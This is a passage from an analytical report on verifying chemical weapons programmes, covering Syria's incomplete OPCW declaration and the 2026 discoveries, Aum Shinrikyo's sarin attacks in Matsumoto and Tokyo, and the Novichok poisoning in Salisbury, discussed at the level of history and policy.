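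The OPCW has since verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals that left the country and all 27 production facilities, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). That was a large achievement during a civil war. But inspectors had checked what they received against a list that Syria had written, so a perfect match could not show that the list was complete. Politicians sometimes left out this qualification, as Kerry did in July 2014 when he said that the deal had removed 100 per cent of Syria's chemical weapons.

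### Why inspectors distrusted the declaration

The OPCW created a Declaration Assessment Team in April 2014 to resolve the gaps in Syria's account. Its experts questioned Syrian officials, compared their statements with records and took samples, mostly at places Syria had already declared. They could therefore find contradictions even without knowing where any hidden weapons were.

Chemical samples contradicted some of Syria's declarations. Samples from a military research centre contained traces linked to sarin and VX, although Syria had declared no such work there. In 2016 the Director-General told members that most of 122 samples from several locations indicated potentially undeclared activity. Syria also declared that one production facility had never made chemical weapons, but the OPCW had evidence that nerve agents had been made or put into munitions there. In June 2024 the UN's disarmament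 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was still reporting unexpected chemicals at declared sites, according to United Nations (2025).

Syria also said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and then used or destroyed them, but inspectors could not confirm this. It said research had consumed 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of mustard, which inspectors found implausible because research needs only a small fraction of those amounts.

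Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by 2021. It often made the changes only after inspectors had confronted it with evidence, much as Iraq had done in the 1990s. Although an amendment can be a sign of honesty, and a government fighting a civil war might well make mistakes about a secret programme, Syria offered few original records to support its new versions.

The team had the right to go anywhere, but it could make progress only while Damascus cooperated. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's lead expert, and the OPCW would not send the others without him. Formal consultations in Damascus stopped for more than two and a half years, as the United Nations noted when they resumed in the autumn of 2023.

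The OPCW has raised 26 issues about Syria's declaration since 2014 and resolved seven. The number of open issues rose from 17 in June 2024 to 19 in May 2026 because inspectors were also adding new ones. These issues involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. Russia argues that the OPCW dragged out the process to put pressure on Damascus. There is some evidence against this, since the OPCW resolved seven issues and kept the case open after the government changed.

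The inspectors had good evidence that Syria's account was wrong, but they could not show what was missing or where it was. As with Iraq's missing bombs, only a search could rule out bad records as the explanation.

### What the sarin attacks revealed about the stockpile

Accounting for Syria's stockpile could not show whether the government still had chemical weapons, but the attacks of 2017 provided evidence that it did. Syria had supposedly surrendered all its ingredients for sarin by June 2014. But in the spring of 2017 its air force dropped sarin on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the impurities matched those in the government's own sarin. The government had either kept some of its ingredients or made more, and both would have broken the CWC.

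Investigators had to identify who used the sarin before anyone could draw this conclusion. If rebels or Islamic State had released it, the attack would have shown little about what the government still owned.

The chlorine attacks were weaker evidence of a hidden stockpile because a government can load ordinary industrial chlorine into weapons shortly before an attack.

In July 2020, the Executive Council used the Ltamenah findings to demand information about the hidden stages of Syria's chemical weapons programme. It gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still possessed, and resolve every open issue about its original declaration. Syria completed none of these steps, which led to the suspension of its rights.

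The OPCW had known of serious gaps in Syria's declaration since 2014, but its members imposed a penalty only after investigators had blamed Syria for particular attacks. Sarin in villagers' blood was harder to dismiss as a bookkeeping error than gaps in a declaration, and a majority of states was willing to act on that evidence.

Even so, the attacks showed only that a stock existed, not how large it was or where to find it. None of the attacks that investigators have attributed came after April 2018, so attacks stopped providing new evidence while the weapons stayed in storage. In May 2021 the UN was still reporting the same problems, as the title of Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021) suggests. If Assad's government had never used the weapons, inspectors would have had little evidence beyond their samples and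 the missing bombs.

### Access after the fall of Assad

Assad's fall in December 2024 removed the main obstacle to inspection but created new dangers. Guards abandoned military sites, leaving them open to looters, and Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons facilities to keep any weapons there from armed groups. Even when air strikes destroy weapons, they can scatter chemicals and bury evidence that inspectors need.

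The new government let OPCW teams return in March 2025. The OPCW had information that more than 100 places might have been involved in chemical weapons work, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. The list included any place with a possible role in the programme, so it did not mean there were more than 100 hidden depots. By late May 2026, teams had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples. They judged that Syria might have to declare at least four of the locations.

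Inspectors could now also question former programme staff without Assad's security services in control. The old government had been able to protect its secrets by keeping quiet, but the new authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that by June, Syria counted 32 site visits and over 60,000 pages. The inspectors' difficulty was now reading everything and deciding where to dig.

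In August 2025 a team took samples from decaying buried barrels, and analysis found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Four more samples, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. The United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* separately reported evidence of nerve agents at a site in Syria.

The army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area that Syria had reported to the OPCW. Even with access to the site, nobody can now inspect the cylinders, so their loss matters whatever they held. It also shows that a cooperative government may fail to secure a stockpile that its hostile predecessor had guarded.

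War in the region caused further delays. In September 2025 the United Kingdom complained in *This is a window of opportunity to end the threat* (UK Government, 2025) that Israeli military action was holding up inspections. On 17 March 2026 the OPCW withdrew its staff from Syria because of threats to several locations there. The staff returned once conditions improved.

### The discovery of May 2026

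In early May 2026 the OPCW sent a team to several undeclared sites it considered high priorities in Syria's central and northern coastal areas. The team found dozens of chemical munitions, including bombs and rockets, along with separately stored chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. It was still in the field when the OPCW announced the find in its monthly report.

Investigators already knew these types of weapons from the attacks. According to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an American diplomat identified them at the Security Council as M4000 bombs, similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun, and Volcano rockets, similar to those used at Ghouta. The rockets could matter especially for Ghouta, which neither attribution body has investigated. If the documents show which unit held them, they may give prosecutors evidence that the flight paths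 of the rockets fired in 2013 could not.

British and French diplomats treated the find as proof that Assad had deceived inspectors. Russia urged caution. Its representative told the Council in June that the OPCW was rushing to assign blame. In September, Russia told the Council that armed groups had controlled much of Syria during the war and that some had used chemical weapons themselves.

Islamic State did make and fire mustard shells, but rebels are unlikely to have made the bombs, because they had no crewed aircraft to drop them from. A stronger reason for caution is that former rebels now run the country, took part in the search and have an obvious interest in incriminating Assad. However, OPCW inspectors were present and had chosen these sites as priorities. Their analysis of the documents should make it easier to check where the weapons came from.

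In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add one production facility, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two facilities, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs, where it was storing the material. The OPCW could then apply its ordinary procedure to weapons that had been outside it for more than twelve years. Inspectors checked Syria's new inventory against the actual contents, and the Executive Council approved a plan for verifying the destruction.

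### The first destruction since 2014

Destruction began in August 2026, and the OPCW announced it on 2 September. Its inspectors had verified the irreversible destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had confirmed destroyed since 2014. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) explains that the bombs belonged to the treaty's third category of chemical weapons, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment. Workers could therefore break them up mechanically without neutralising a nerve agent.

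These 42 empty bombs are a small part of the problem inspectors had described. Even if all of them were among the roughly 2,000 that Syria claimed to have converted, nearly all of that group would remain unaccounted for. Syria may well have converted some of those bombs, as it said, and its air force certainly used others.

Denmark told the Security Council in September that the Syrian army had uncovered more ingredients and materials since June. On 24 November the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told a conference that a team had identified suspected equipment for producing or using chemical weapons earlier that month (Ibrahim 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Dallafior had recently visited Damascus, where Syrian ministers agreed to speed up the work. On 23 November a Syrian minister had told the same conference that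 the country had destroyed its first "chemical missile" (Attal 2026, *Al-Saleh*). The minister may have been loosely describing the August operation, since Dallafior spoke only of bombs.

In October 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council allowed Syria, in exceptional cases, to destroy dangerous remnants on the spot instead of first moving them to an approved facility. Moving a corroded shell can be riskier than destroying it where it lies, but fast destruction can also remove evidence of past attacks, so the OPCW is drawing up rules with Syria to protect that evidence. Russia calls the Council's decision a dangerous precedent. Unlike Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991, the process still requires inspectors to verify it.

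Syria has also begun to pursue people who worked on the programme, and in 2026 it detained 18 suspects, including senior military, political and technical officials. At least four were already under European, British or American sanctions, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. In September Syria told the Security Council that it was preparing the first court hearing.

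### Did the 2013 deal fail?

The deal is easy to criticise. Assad avoided air strikes by promising to give up all his chemical weapons, then kept some of them and used sarin again less than four years later. His forces also turned to chlorine, which they could obtain without rebuilding the declared programme. The Security Council never imposed the measures it had threatened in resolution 2118, and American officials praised the deal while inspectors were still finding gaps in Syria's declaration.

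The deal's defenders can point out that Syria declared 1,300 tonnes, more than the 1,000 or so tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients that the United States had estimated it held. This suggests that the declaration covered most of the arsenal that existed in 2013. It cannot prove it, because foreign intelligence agencies may have missed the same stores as the inspectors, and Syria could have made more later.

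Air strikes would probably have removed much less than the deal did. Bombing can damage a factory, but it cannot safely destroy hundreds of tonnes of chemicals spread across a country at war. In 2014 Islamic State seized much of eastern Syria, along with several army bases. It later made crude mustard, and a captured government stockpile could have given it far more dangerous weapons. The deal also gave the OPCW samples from Syria's programme, which helped chemists trace the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun.

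The evidence so far suggests that the deal removed most of the arsenal. The newly found weapons are serious, but the finds reported by November 2026 are far smaller than the stockpile shipped out of Syria in 2014. This judgment could change, because 19 issues were still open in September and inspectors still had many suspected sites to visit. France's representative said in June that the discovery was only beginning to reveal the hidden programme.

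Removing most of an arsenal is still a poor result for a treaty that bans all of it. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun required only a small remnant of Syria's programme. Finding the rest has also been expensive. By May 2026, governments had given or pledged 64.3 million euros for the OPCW's later missions in Syria, which include investigations of attacks. The fund for destroying the declared weapons had received just over 48 million euros, though this excludes much of the practical help governments provided, such as ships.

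The deal worked best while Assad faced an immediate threat of force and inspectors had a visible quantity of chemicals to remove. Once the last declared shipment had left Latakia, the threat faded and the remaining dispute was about laboratory traces and missing records. Assad could prolong that dispute for years with few consequences. Inspectors could see what he had kept only after rebels defeated him, which the deal had not provided for.

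## Aum Shinrikyo: secret sarin production and an attack blamed on a bystander

Iraq and Syria used the powers of a state to hide their chemical weapons. Aum Shinrikyo was a private religious group in Japan with no army to keep inspectors out, yet it began making the nerve agent sarin in 1993. It killed people with sarin in two public attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Chemists identified the poison used in Matsumoto within six days, but the police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

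### A registered religion with a weapons plant

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. He came to teach that the world was heading for destruction and that only his followers would survive. By 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, and many more in Russia. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts its assets at more than $1 billion.

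*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the weapons programme and draws on interviews with insiders, some of them on death row. In 1989 Aum applied to the Tokyo authorities for registration as a religious corporation, which brought tax advantages and legal protection against state interference. Officials first refused because parents had complained that Aum was taking in their children. Followers confronted the officials, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor, and the authorities registered Aum that August.

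By then Aum members had strangled a follower who wanted to leave. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Someone found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' flat, but the police did not solve the case until 1995.

Aum first tried biological weapons, spraying parts of Tokyo with what it hoped were botulinum toxin and anthrax, but harmed nobody. It had more success with chemicals. In the summer of 1993 Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, made a few grams of sarin in a small laboratory at Aum's compound in Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. Hideo Murai, the head of Aum's science projects, then told him to make about 70 tonnes.

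Aum built a factory, which it called Satyan 7, to produce sarin. Front companies bought the equipment and chemicals, about 100 followers worked on the plant, and the UN later estimated that the building and its contents had cost $30 million. The plant never produced any sarin, and all the sarin that Aum used came from laboratories. The plant's managers had no experience of running an industrial plant, and hurried welding left the pipes leaking. Aum shut the plant down in December 1994.

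Danzig and colleagues said in their first edition that the factory made a little sarin, but withdrew the claim after more interviews. The police had seized the factory and several of the people who ran the programme were willing to talk, yet correcting this basic fact about what the factory had produced still took more than 15 years.

The laboratory work was dangerous too. In December 1993, Murai and another senior member, Tomomitsu Niimi, tried to spray sarin at the leader of a rival religious group. Their truck caught fire, and Niimi needed an antidote to survive. The accidents did not stop Aum. Asahara gave the secret work to a small circle of trusted followers, several of whom lacked the skills for it, and they could not easily ask outsiders for help.

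### Early warnings in Japan and Australia

Police disrupted the programme in 1990 without knowing that it existed. Aum had used a front company to buy land in the village of Namino, where it planned to make chlorine and other chemical weapons. That October the police arrested three Aum leaders over the land purchase. Aum assumed that officers would soon search the site, so it dismantled the equipment and removed the evidence.

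In June 1993 about 100 people complained of foul fumes from an Aum building in Tokyo, where followers were spraying their supposed anthrax. Police visited and took samples, but according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Aum moved the work to Kamikuishiki. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that Asahara began to mention sarin in his sermons that year.

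In September 1993 Asahara and 24 followers flew to Perth with gas masks, digging tools and chemicals. Australian customs officers found hydrochloric acid in bottles labelled as hand soap. A court fined two of the travellers 2,400 Australian dollars each for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft. The group bought replacement chemicals and flew on to Banjawarn, a remote sheep station where it apparently wanted to look for uranium. The Australian authorities treated the chemicals as a matter of air safety, although they refused the visitors new visas in October.

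After the Tokyo attack, the Australian Federal Police examined Banjawarn and concluded that Aum had tested a nerve agent on sheep there. They found 29 dead sheep, a Japanese document with symbols for dead and injured animals, and soil containing traces of a chemical that sarin leaves behind. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) presents the test as fact.

Danzig and colleagues are more doubtful. Tsuchiya told them that he had never heard of such a test, and Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, dismissed it as an internet rumour. Some of the sheep had died of head injuries. A chemist who reviewed the evidence for them noted that the police had not reported testing whether rotting sheep could produce the same chemical signal. The test may have happened, but it has not been proved. Even if it did happen, it could not have served as a warning, because nobody looked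 for evidence of it until 1995.

### Matsumoto, 27 June 1994

Aum was fighting a lawsuit over land in Matsumoto and expected to lose. Asahara decided to kill the three judges before they could rule. His followers arrived too late to catch them at the courthouse, so they drove to a car park beside the judges' residence and released sarin from a converted truck for about ten minutes. The breeze carried much of the gas into neighbouring flats and houses. Seven people died that summer, and an eighth died in 2008 after 14 years in a coma. Estimates of the injured range from 200 to more than 500. The judges survived, and the court postponed its ruling.

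Doctors soon suspected organophosphate poisoning because the victims' blood had low enzyme levels. Organophosphates include many pesticides as well as nerve agents. On 3 July a police laboratory found breakdown products of sarin, according to the US National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). This took about as long as the first UN mission to Iran had taken to confirm chemical attacks, although the Japanese chemists did not know they were looking for a weapon.

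Police first suspected the wrong man, Yoshiyuki Kono, a machinery salesman who lived next to the car park. His wife, Sumiko, fell unconscious, and he called the emergency services at 11:09 p.m., 29 minutes before the next call, according to The Japan Times (2014). Police found chemicals at his house and made him their chief suspect. They thought he might have released the gas by accident while mixing weedkiller for his garden.

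This theory was reasonable for the first few days. A pesticide could have explained the blood tests, and an accident at home was far more likely than a nerve agent attack by strangers. But Kono had called first because he lived beside where the attackers released the gas. The theory stopped making sense once the laboratory identified sarin, because nobody could have produced sarin from the chemicals in his house. Witnesses had also seen people releasing gas from a vehicle, and investigators found traces of sarin near that spot.

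The police nevertheless kept him under suspicion. They pressured and lied to his children and leaked their suspicions to reporters, according to *The Sentencing of Asahara*. Kono was recovering from the poisoning himself, and he received hate mail while his wife, Sumiko, lay in a coma. She was the eighth victim and never regained consciousness. *Kōno Yoshiyuki* notes that many newspapers apologised after the Tokyo attack proved them wrong. Kono later campaigned against press abuses, as described in The Japan Times' *Falsely accused seek system to make press clean up its act* (2000).

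Unlike many of the investigators in Syria, the police in Matsumoto had full access and full legal powers. They failed to identify the culprits because the attackers had driven away, the sarin did not show who had brought it, and the most visible person at the scene was a victim.

### The trail to Mount Fuji

Police in Nagano prefecture, which includes Matsumoto, had better evidence about who had made the sarin. Within a month of the attack, they had traced purchases of the sarin's ingredients to an Aum front company, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ).

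On 9 July 1994, twelve days after the attack, a serious leak at Satyan 7 spread a strong smell over the farms around the Kamikuishiki compound, and plants nearby reportedly died. Police came, but Aum would not let them in, and they did not pursue the matter. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that Aum then destroyed the truck it had used in Matsumoto, apparently because it feared a search.

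The factory leaked again in November, and this time the police took soil from just outside the compound. The soil contained two chemicals associated with sarin, one of which Danzig and colleagues regard as conclusive evidence of sarin production. Because the plant was undoubtedly Aum's, the soil linked the group to sarin, which the evidence from the attack had not done. The police also had records of an Aum company buying the ingredients.

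The public learned of the soil samples on 1 January 1995 from a front-page report in the *Yomiuri Shimbun*. Aum denied making sarin, and Asahara claimed that enemies had sprayed it on the compound. That same month Kyle Olson, an American analyst, warned that terrorists had carried out the Matsumoto attack as a rehearsal and would strike the Tokyo subway next. He did not name Aum, but other commentators hinted at it.

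Meanwhile Aum was using VX against individuals. In December 1994, on a street in Osaka, its members attacked Tadahiro Hamaguchi, whom they suspected of informing the police. He died in hospital several days later, and the Osaka police did not recognise the cause. So even a fatal nerve agent attack in public could go undetected when it had only one victim.

### Why the police did not act sooner

The National Academies attribute the delay largely to Japan's religious corporation law, which restricted investigations into the activities and beliefs of registered groups. Aum also had a reputation for suing its critics. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so, as Danzig and colleagues explain, the police could pursue Aum only over a specific crime, such as a murder, an assault or a kidnapping. They also describe the Japanese police as fragmented. Matsumoto and Kamikuishiki were in different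 prefectures, each with its own force.

These obstacles only partly explain the delay. The police had arrested three Aum leaders over a land deal in 1990, when the group was already a registered religion. The Matsumoto attack was murder regardless of the law on sarin, and by late 1994 the purchases and soil samples had given investigators good reason to look for the killers at Kamikuishiki. Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigations at the National Police Agency, later regretted the "indecision", according to the Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'*. He said the police could have searched Aum's buildings before completing their other inquiries, because they suspected sarin was inside.

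Japan banned the production and possession of sarin in April 1995, a month after the subway attack. It had signed the CWC in 1993, but the treaty was not yet in force. *Can We Prevent the Use of Chemical Weapons by Terrorists?* (1995) points out that the CWC mainly addresses the behaviour of states, though many of its provisions could also help prevent chemical terrorism.

The most relevant provision requires each member to make the treaty's bans binding on people in its territory. Under such a law, the soil samples alone could have justified a search of Satyan 7. Routine OPCW inspections would probably not have found the undeclared plant. Japan would still have needed police willing to confront Aum.

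### The Tokyo subway attack and the confessions

On 28 February 1995 Aum members kidnapped Kiyoshi Kariya, a notary whose sister belonged to the group, and he died while they held him captive. Fingerprints linked an Aum member to the crime, which finally gave the police a case they were ready to pursue. They planned to search Aum's buildings on 22 March. Aum's leaders learned of the plan, and on 18 March they began to prepare an attack on Tokyo, probably to disrupt the search.

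Aum no longer had a stock of sarin. After the newspaper report in January, its members had destroyed about 20 litres of it, along with other chemicals, and placed a statue of the Buddha at the entrance to Satyan 7. But Nakagawa had hidden one key ingredient, and the chemists used it to hurriedly make an impure batch of sarin.

On the morning of 20 March, five men punctured bags of sarin on five trains heading for Kasumigaseki, the station that serves Japan's government ministries and police headquarters. The Star's *From Armageddon to afterlife* (2025) puts the death toll at 14, while older sources give 12 or 13. Counts of the injured run to more than 6,000, but most were not badly hurt. *Chronology of Aum Shinrikyo's CBW Activities* (Ballard, Pate and colleagues, 2005) lists 17 people as critically injured, 37 as severely injured and 984 as slightly injured.

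A police laboratory identified the sarin by 11 a.m., about three hours after the attack, but nobody told the hospitals, which learned of it from television. A doctor who had treated victims in Matsumoto recognised the symptoms in news reports and alerted hospitals in Tokyo. Meanwhile, many rescuers and medical staff were exposed, some from the victims' clothing.

Suspicion fell on Aum within days, because the police were already investigating it. They began their raids on 22 March, as planned, and found large stocks of chemicals. Asahara claimed these were for ordinary manufacturing, but experts consulted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did not believe him. By early September the police had carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 people, including Asahara. Aum members still placed cyanide devices in Tokyo stations in May and July, but these killed nobody.

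The police used the confessions to solve the older crimes. Tsuchiya admitted making the sarin for the Matsumoto attack and said the judges had been the target. Other members confessed to murdering the Sakamoto family, and the police recovered the bodies.

The penalties were far heavier than any Iraq or Syria faced for their attacks. Aum lost its religious status, and courts convicted more than 100 of its members. A court sentenced Asahara to death in February 2004 (ICSA, 2009), and Japan executed him and 12 followers in July 2018. Aum had no diplomatic protection and no ally with a veto to shield it once the police had their evidence.

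The threat of discovery prompted Aum to attack when it did, but it had also made Aum destroy its purer sarin two months earlier. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the attack would have killed more people if Aum had kept that stock. They describe the police as remarkably lax, but find that even occasional searches, or the expectation of them, seriously damaged the programme.

### Is hidden production easy or hard?

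Some analysts conclude that a private group can do a great deal without help. The Strategist finds it most alarming that Aum did not have to steal its weapons, and argues that with a little more time or luck the group could have killed tens of thousands. Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, also thinks such groups can produce chemical and biological agents. Tsuchiya's work supports this view, since he made his first sarin within about a month of getting his equipment, working mainly from published literature. Nakagawa believed Aum would have reached mass production within a few years.

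But Aum had enormous wealth, trained scientists and years without serious police attention, and its $30 million factory and most of its chemical attacks still failed. The National Academies call its capability remarkable, because making even kilograms of a nerve agent would normally take the resources of a state. Nakagawa's forecast is also weak evidence, since he was a doctor with no experience of industrial chemistry and had been part of the programme.

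Quantity explains much of this disagreement. Aum fairly easily made kilograms of sarin in a laboratory, where its purchases were almost the only sign an outsider could have noticed. Its failed attempt to make tonnes required a large building that leaked, smelled and contaminated the soil outside. A ban on production is therefore much more likely to catch a factory than a laboratory, but the laboratory made enough sarin for the attacks in both Matsumoto and Tokyo.

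Aum's success is also little evidence of skill at hiding, because the group continued for months after the police had traced its purchases and found signs of sarin beside its plant. Danzig and colleagues think that a plant the size of Satyan 7 would now be more likely to attract police attention, but that a group could still conceal small-scale production.

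## Novichok and other poisons used in assassinations

When Aum killed a man with VX on a street in Osaka, the police did not recognise the cause. Governments have also used nerve agents against individuals, and some of those attacks were much easier to detect. In the best-documented case, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. He survived, but the poison later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents in secret, and Russia had never declared them to the OPCW.

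### A weapon missing from Russia's declaration

The fullest public account is *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025). Hughes, a retired British judge, chaired a public inquiry that heard 40 witnesses in open session and also examined secret intelligence. The inquiry could not convict anyone, but "sure" in its report means beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the "reasonable grounds" used for the attacks in Syria.

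In the 1970s GosNIIOKhT, a state chemical institute in Moscow, ran a secret programme called Foliant to develop a new class of nerve agents. Its chemists reportedly made many variants by 1990, though only a handful reached acceptance testing. While this work went on, the Soviet government claimed to have stopped producing chemical weapons.

Outsiders learned of the programme from people who had worked on it. Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist, had worked at GosNIIOKhT since 1965 and ended his career there as head of the department that guarded against foreign technical spying. In September 1992 he and Lev Fyodorov, a chemist who feared that the work could contaminate Moscow's air and water, described the programme in a Moscow newspaper. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov that October and charged him with revealing state secrets, which supported his account. They dropped the case in 1994.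 Vladimir Uglev, a former assistant to the developer of the Novichoks, also spoke publicly.

Before the CWC took effect in 1997, governments therefore had good reason to suspect that Novichoks existed, but the treaty's schedules did not list them. The general purpose criterion banned them anyway, and Russia had to declare any it held. It joined the treaty in November 1997 and declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile of any member, but no Novichoks.

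On 27 September 2017 the OPCW announced that it had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons Russia had declared. As in Syria, inspectors had checked the weapons against a list written by the government that owned them. The attack in Salisbury came less than six months later.

Hughes is sure that Russia's declaration was incomplete and that the country possessed Novichoks from 1997 until at least 2018. He draws on the scientists' accounts and on a letter that Mark Sedwill, then the UK's national security adviser, sent to NATO in April 2018. Sedwill wrote that intelligence showed Russia had produced and stored small quantities in the 2000s. The inquiry's secret evidence also supported this, but the public cannot assess it.

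The British government therefore knew before the attack that Russia had access to Novichoks, but neither it nor any other government asked for a challenge inspection. A request might have exposed intelligence sources, and inspectors would have been looking for a few containers in the world's largest country.

### Salisbury and Amesbury

Skripal had served in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A Russian court convicted him of treason in 2006. Russia pardoned him in 2010 and released him in a prisoner exchange. He settled in Salisbury under his own name.

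On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia, who was visiting from Moscow, collapsed in the centre of Salisbury. Both were unconscious for a long time but recovered. Nick Bailey, a police officer who went to Skripal's house, was also poisoned and survived.

The government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which has a site at Porton Down near Salisbury, identified the specific Novichok in samples from the patients. The UK then asked the OPCW to check the result. An OPCW team visited from 19 to 23 March. Laboratories in other countries confirmed the identification and found that the chemical contained almost no impurities. The OPCW's task was to identify the chemical, and it did not say who had used it.

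On 30 June, in Amesbury, seven miles away, Charlie Rowley and his partner, Dawn Sturgess, opened a box that seemed to contain perfume. Sturgess sprayed the liquid on her wrists and soon collapsed. She died on 8 July. Rowley spilled some on his hands and washed it off. He fell ill later that day but survived. OPCW laboratories found the same type of Novichok in the bottle, at a purity of 97 to 98 per cent.

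The OPCW's laboratories, working to strict time limits, did not try to establish whether the two samples came from a single batch. Dstl, a British government laboratory, later found it highly likely that they did. Only the match in type has therefore been independently confirmed. But the conclusion hardly depends on the match in batch, since nobody had ever found a Novichok in the UK before, and two unrelated ones within four months and seven miles of each other would be an extraordinary coincidence.

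Rowley could not remember where he had found the box. He often searched bins for things to use or sell. On 11 March, a week after the attack on the Skripals, he complained at a police cordon in Salisbury that officers were keeping him from the bins. The city's bins were emptied at least once a week, so Hughes thinks Rowley probably picked up the box within days of the attack and later took it to Amesbury with his belongings.

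The purity of the Novichok used in Salisbury suggests that a state made it. A modern, well-equipped laboratory might be able to make a Novichok, but it would struggle to make one so pure, or to do so safely. Purity also makes a poison harder to trace. Impurities had helped chemists trace the sarin used at Khan Shaykhun to Syria's stockpile, but the Salisbury samples contained very few. The chemical evidence narrowed the list of suspects, but the case against Russia also needed the history of the Novichok programme and evidence about who had been near Skripal's house.

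### The three visitors

Three men flew to London on Friday 2 March 2018 with Russian passports in the names of Alexander Petrov, Ruslan Boshirov and Sergey Fedotov. On Saturday, Petrov and Boshirov took a train to Salisbury and twice walked to the streets around Skripal's house. Cameras show them apparently looking at their phone screens, but the phones did not connect to any mast while they were there. Hughes considers this a precaution against being tracked.

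They returned on Sunday. A camera near the house recorded them at 12:00, and another on a passing bus recorded them walking back towards the city at 12:16. They most likely put the Novichok on the handle of Skripal's front door between those times. They walked to the area once more, and at 13:40 they passed a camera that the Skripals had driven past five minutes earlier. Then they caught a train to London, and at 22:30 a flight to Moscow. Fedotov, who had stayed in London, had already flown home. The authorities did not realise until that evening that they might be dealing with a deliberate attack.

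No camera recorded anyone at Skripal's door. He had turned down an offer of cameras for his house because he did not want to make it conspicuous or live under surveillance. The case against Petrov and Boshirov is therefore circumstantial, but it is very strong. They told the Russian channel RT that they had come as tourists, yet they made four trips to a residential area in the opposite direction from the city centre.

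Their paperwork helped identify them. On a visa application, Boshirov gave his father's year of birth as 1953. The same birth date appears in records of money that someone using the name Boshirov sent to a Vladimir Chepiga in 2011. A Russian military school displays a photograph of a decorated officer who closely resembles Boshirov. The officer is called Anatoliy Vladimirovich Chepiga, and his middle name means "son of Vladimir". Pictures from the 2017 wedding of a GRU general's daughter show Boshirov among the guests.

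Some of the other links are weaker. Russian offices issued the three men's passports at around the same times, but the inquiry accepted that this alone did not prove they were intelligence officers. Together, though, the false job certificates, shared journeys around Europe and family details leave little doubt that they were. The Independent gives the real names of the other two as Alexander Mishkin (Petrov) and Denis Sergeev (Fedotov). British prosecutors have charged all three, but none has stood trial.

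Russia did not take part in the inquiry, but Hughes still considered the suggestion that the British authorities had staged the attack to discredit Russia. The bottle is the best evidence against this, because a British plotter would have had no reason to leave a large amount of nerve agent in a public place, or to rely on a stranger to find it and open it months later.

### From three officers to the president

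Hughes rejects the possibility that GRU officers acted without permission, though some might have wanted revenge because Skripal had betrayed the agency. He argues that Russia probably restricted access to Novichok, and that officers acting privately were unlikely to overturn the state's decision to release Skripal with a presidential pardon. He also cites Jonathan Allen, a senior British diplomat, who testified that Russian officials work under heavy bureaucratic control and would need approval for anything that might have international repercussions.

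The inquiry concluded from this that someone at a very high level must have authorised the attack. It found that the attack would not have gone ahead without Vladimir Putin's approval, because power in Russia is so concentrated in the president.

Access to such poisons has not always been tightly controlled. In 1995 someone killed the Russian banker Ivan Kivelidi and his secretary with a nerve agent, and a chemist from the state programme admitted selling some. Still, a sale in the chaos of the 1990s is weak evidence about access in 2018. The pardon can also be used to argue against state involvement, since it is unclear why the state would kill a man it had agreed to let go. Allen's point is plausible, but it is an expert's view of how Russia usually works, and he is an official of the accusing government.

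Putin's approval is a reasonable inference, but the open evidence includes no order from him or testimony about one. The case against Petrov and Boshirov is much stronger. The British government blurred this difference on the day the inquiry reported. Its *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin* announced a finding that Putin had "personally ordered" the officers' activity, which is a stronger claim than approval.

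### Deniability without secrecy

The attackers in Salisbury took care not to be arrested, but they must have known that the use of a nerve agent was "virtually sure to be detected", as Hughes puts it. Whether the Skripals lived or died, doctors and police were bound to order chemical tests.

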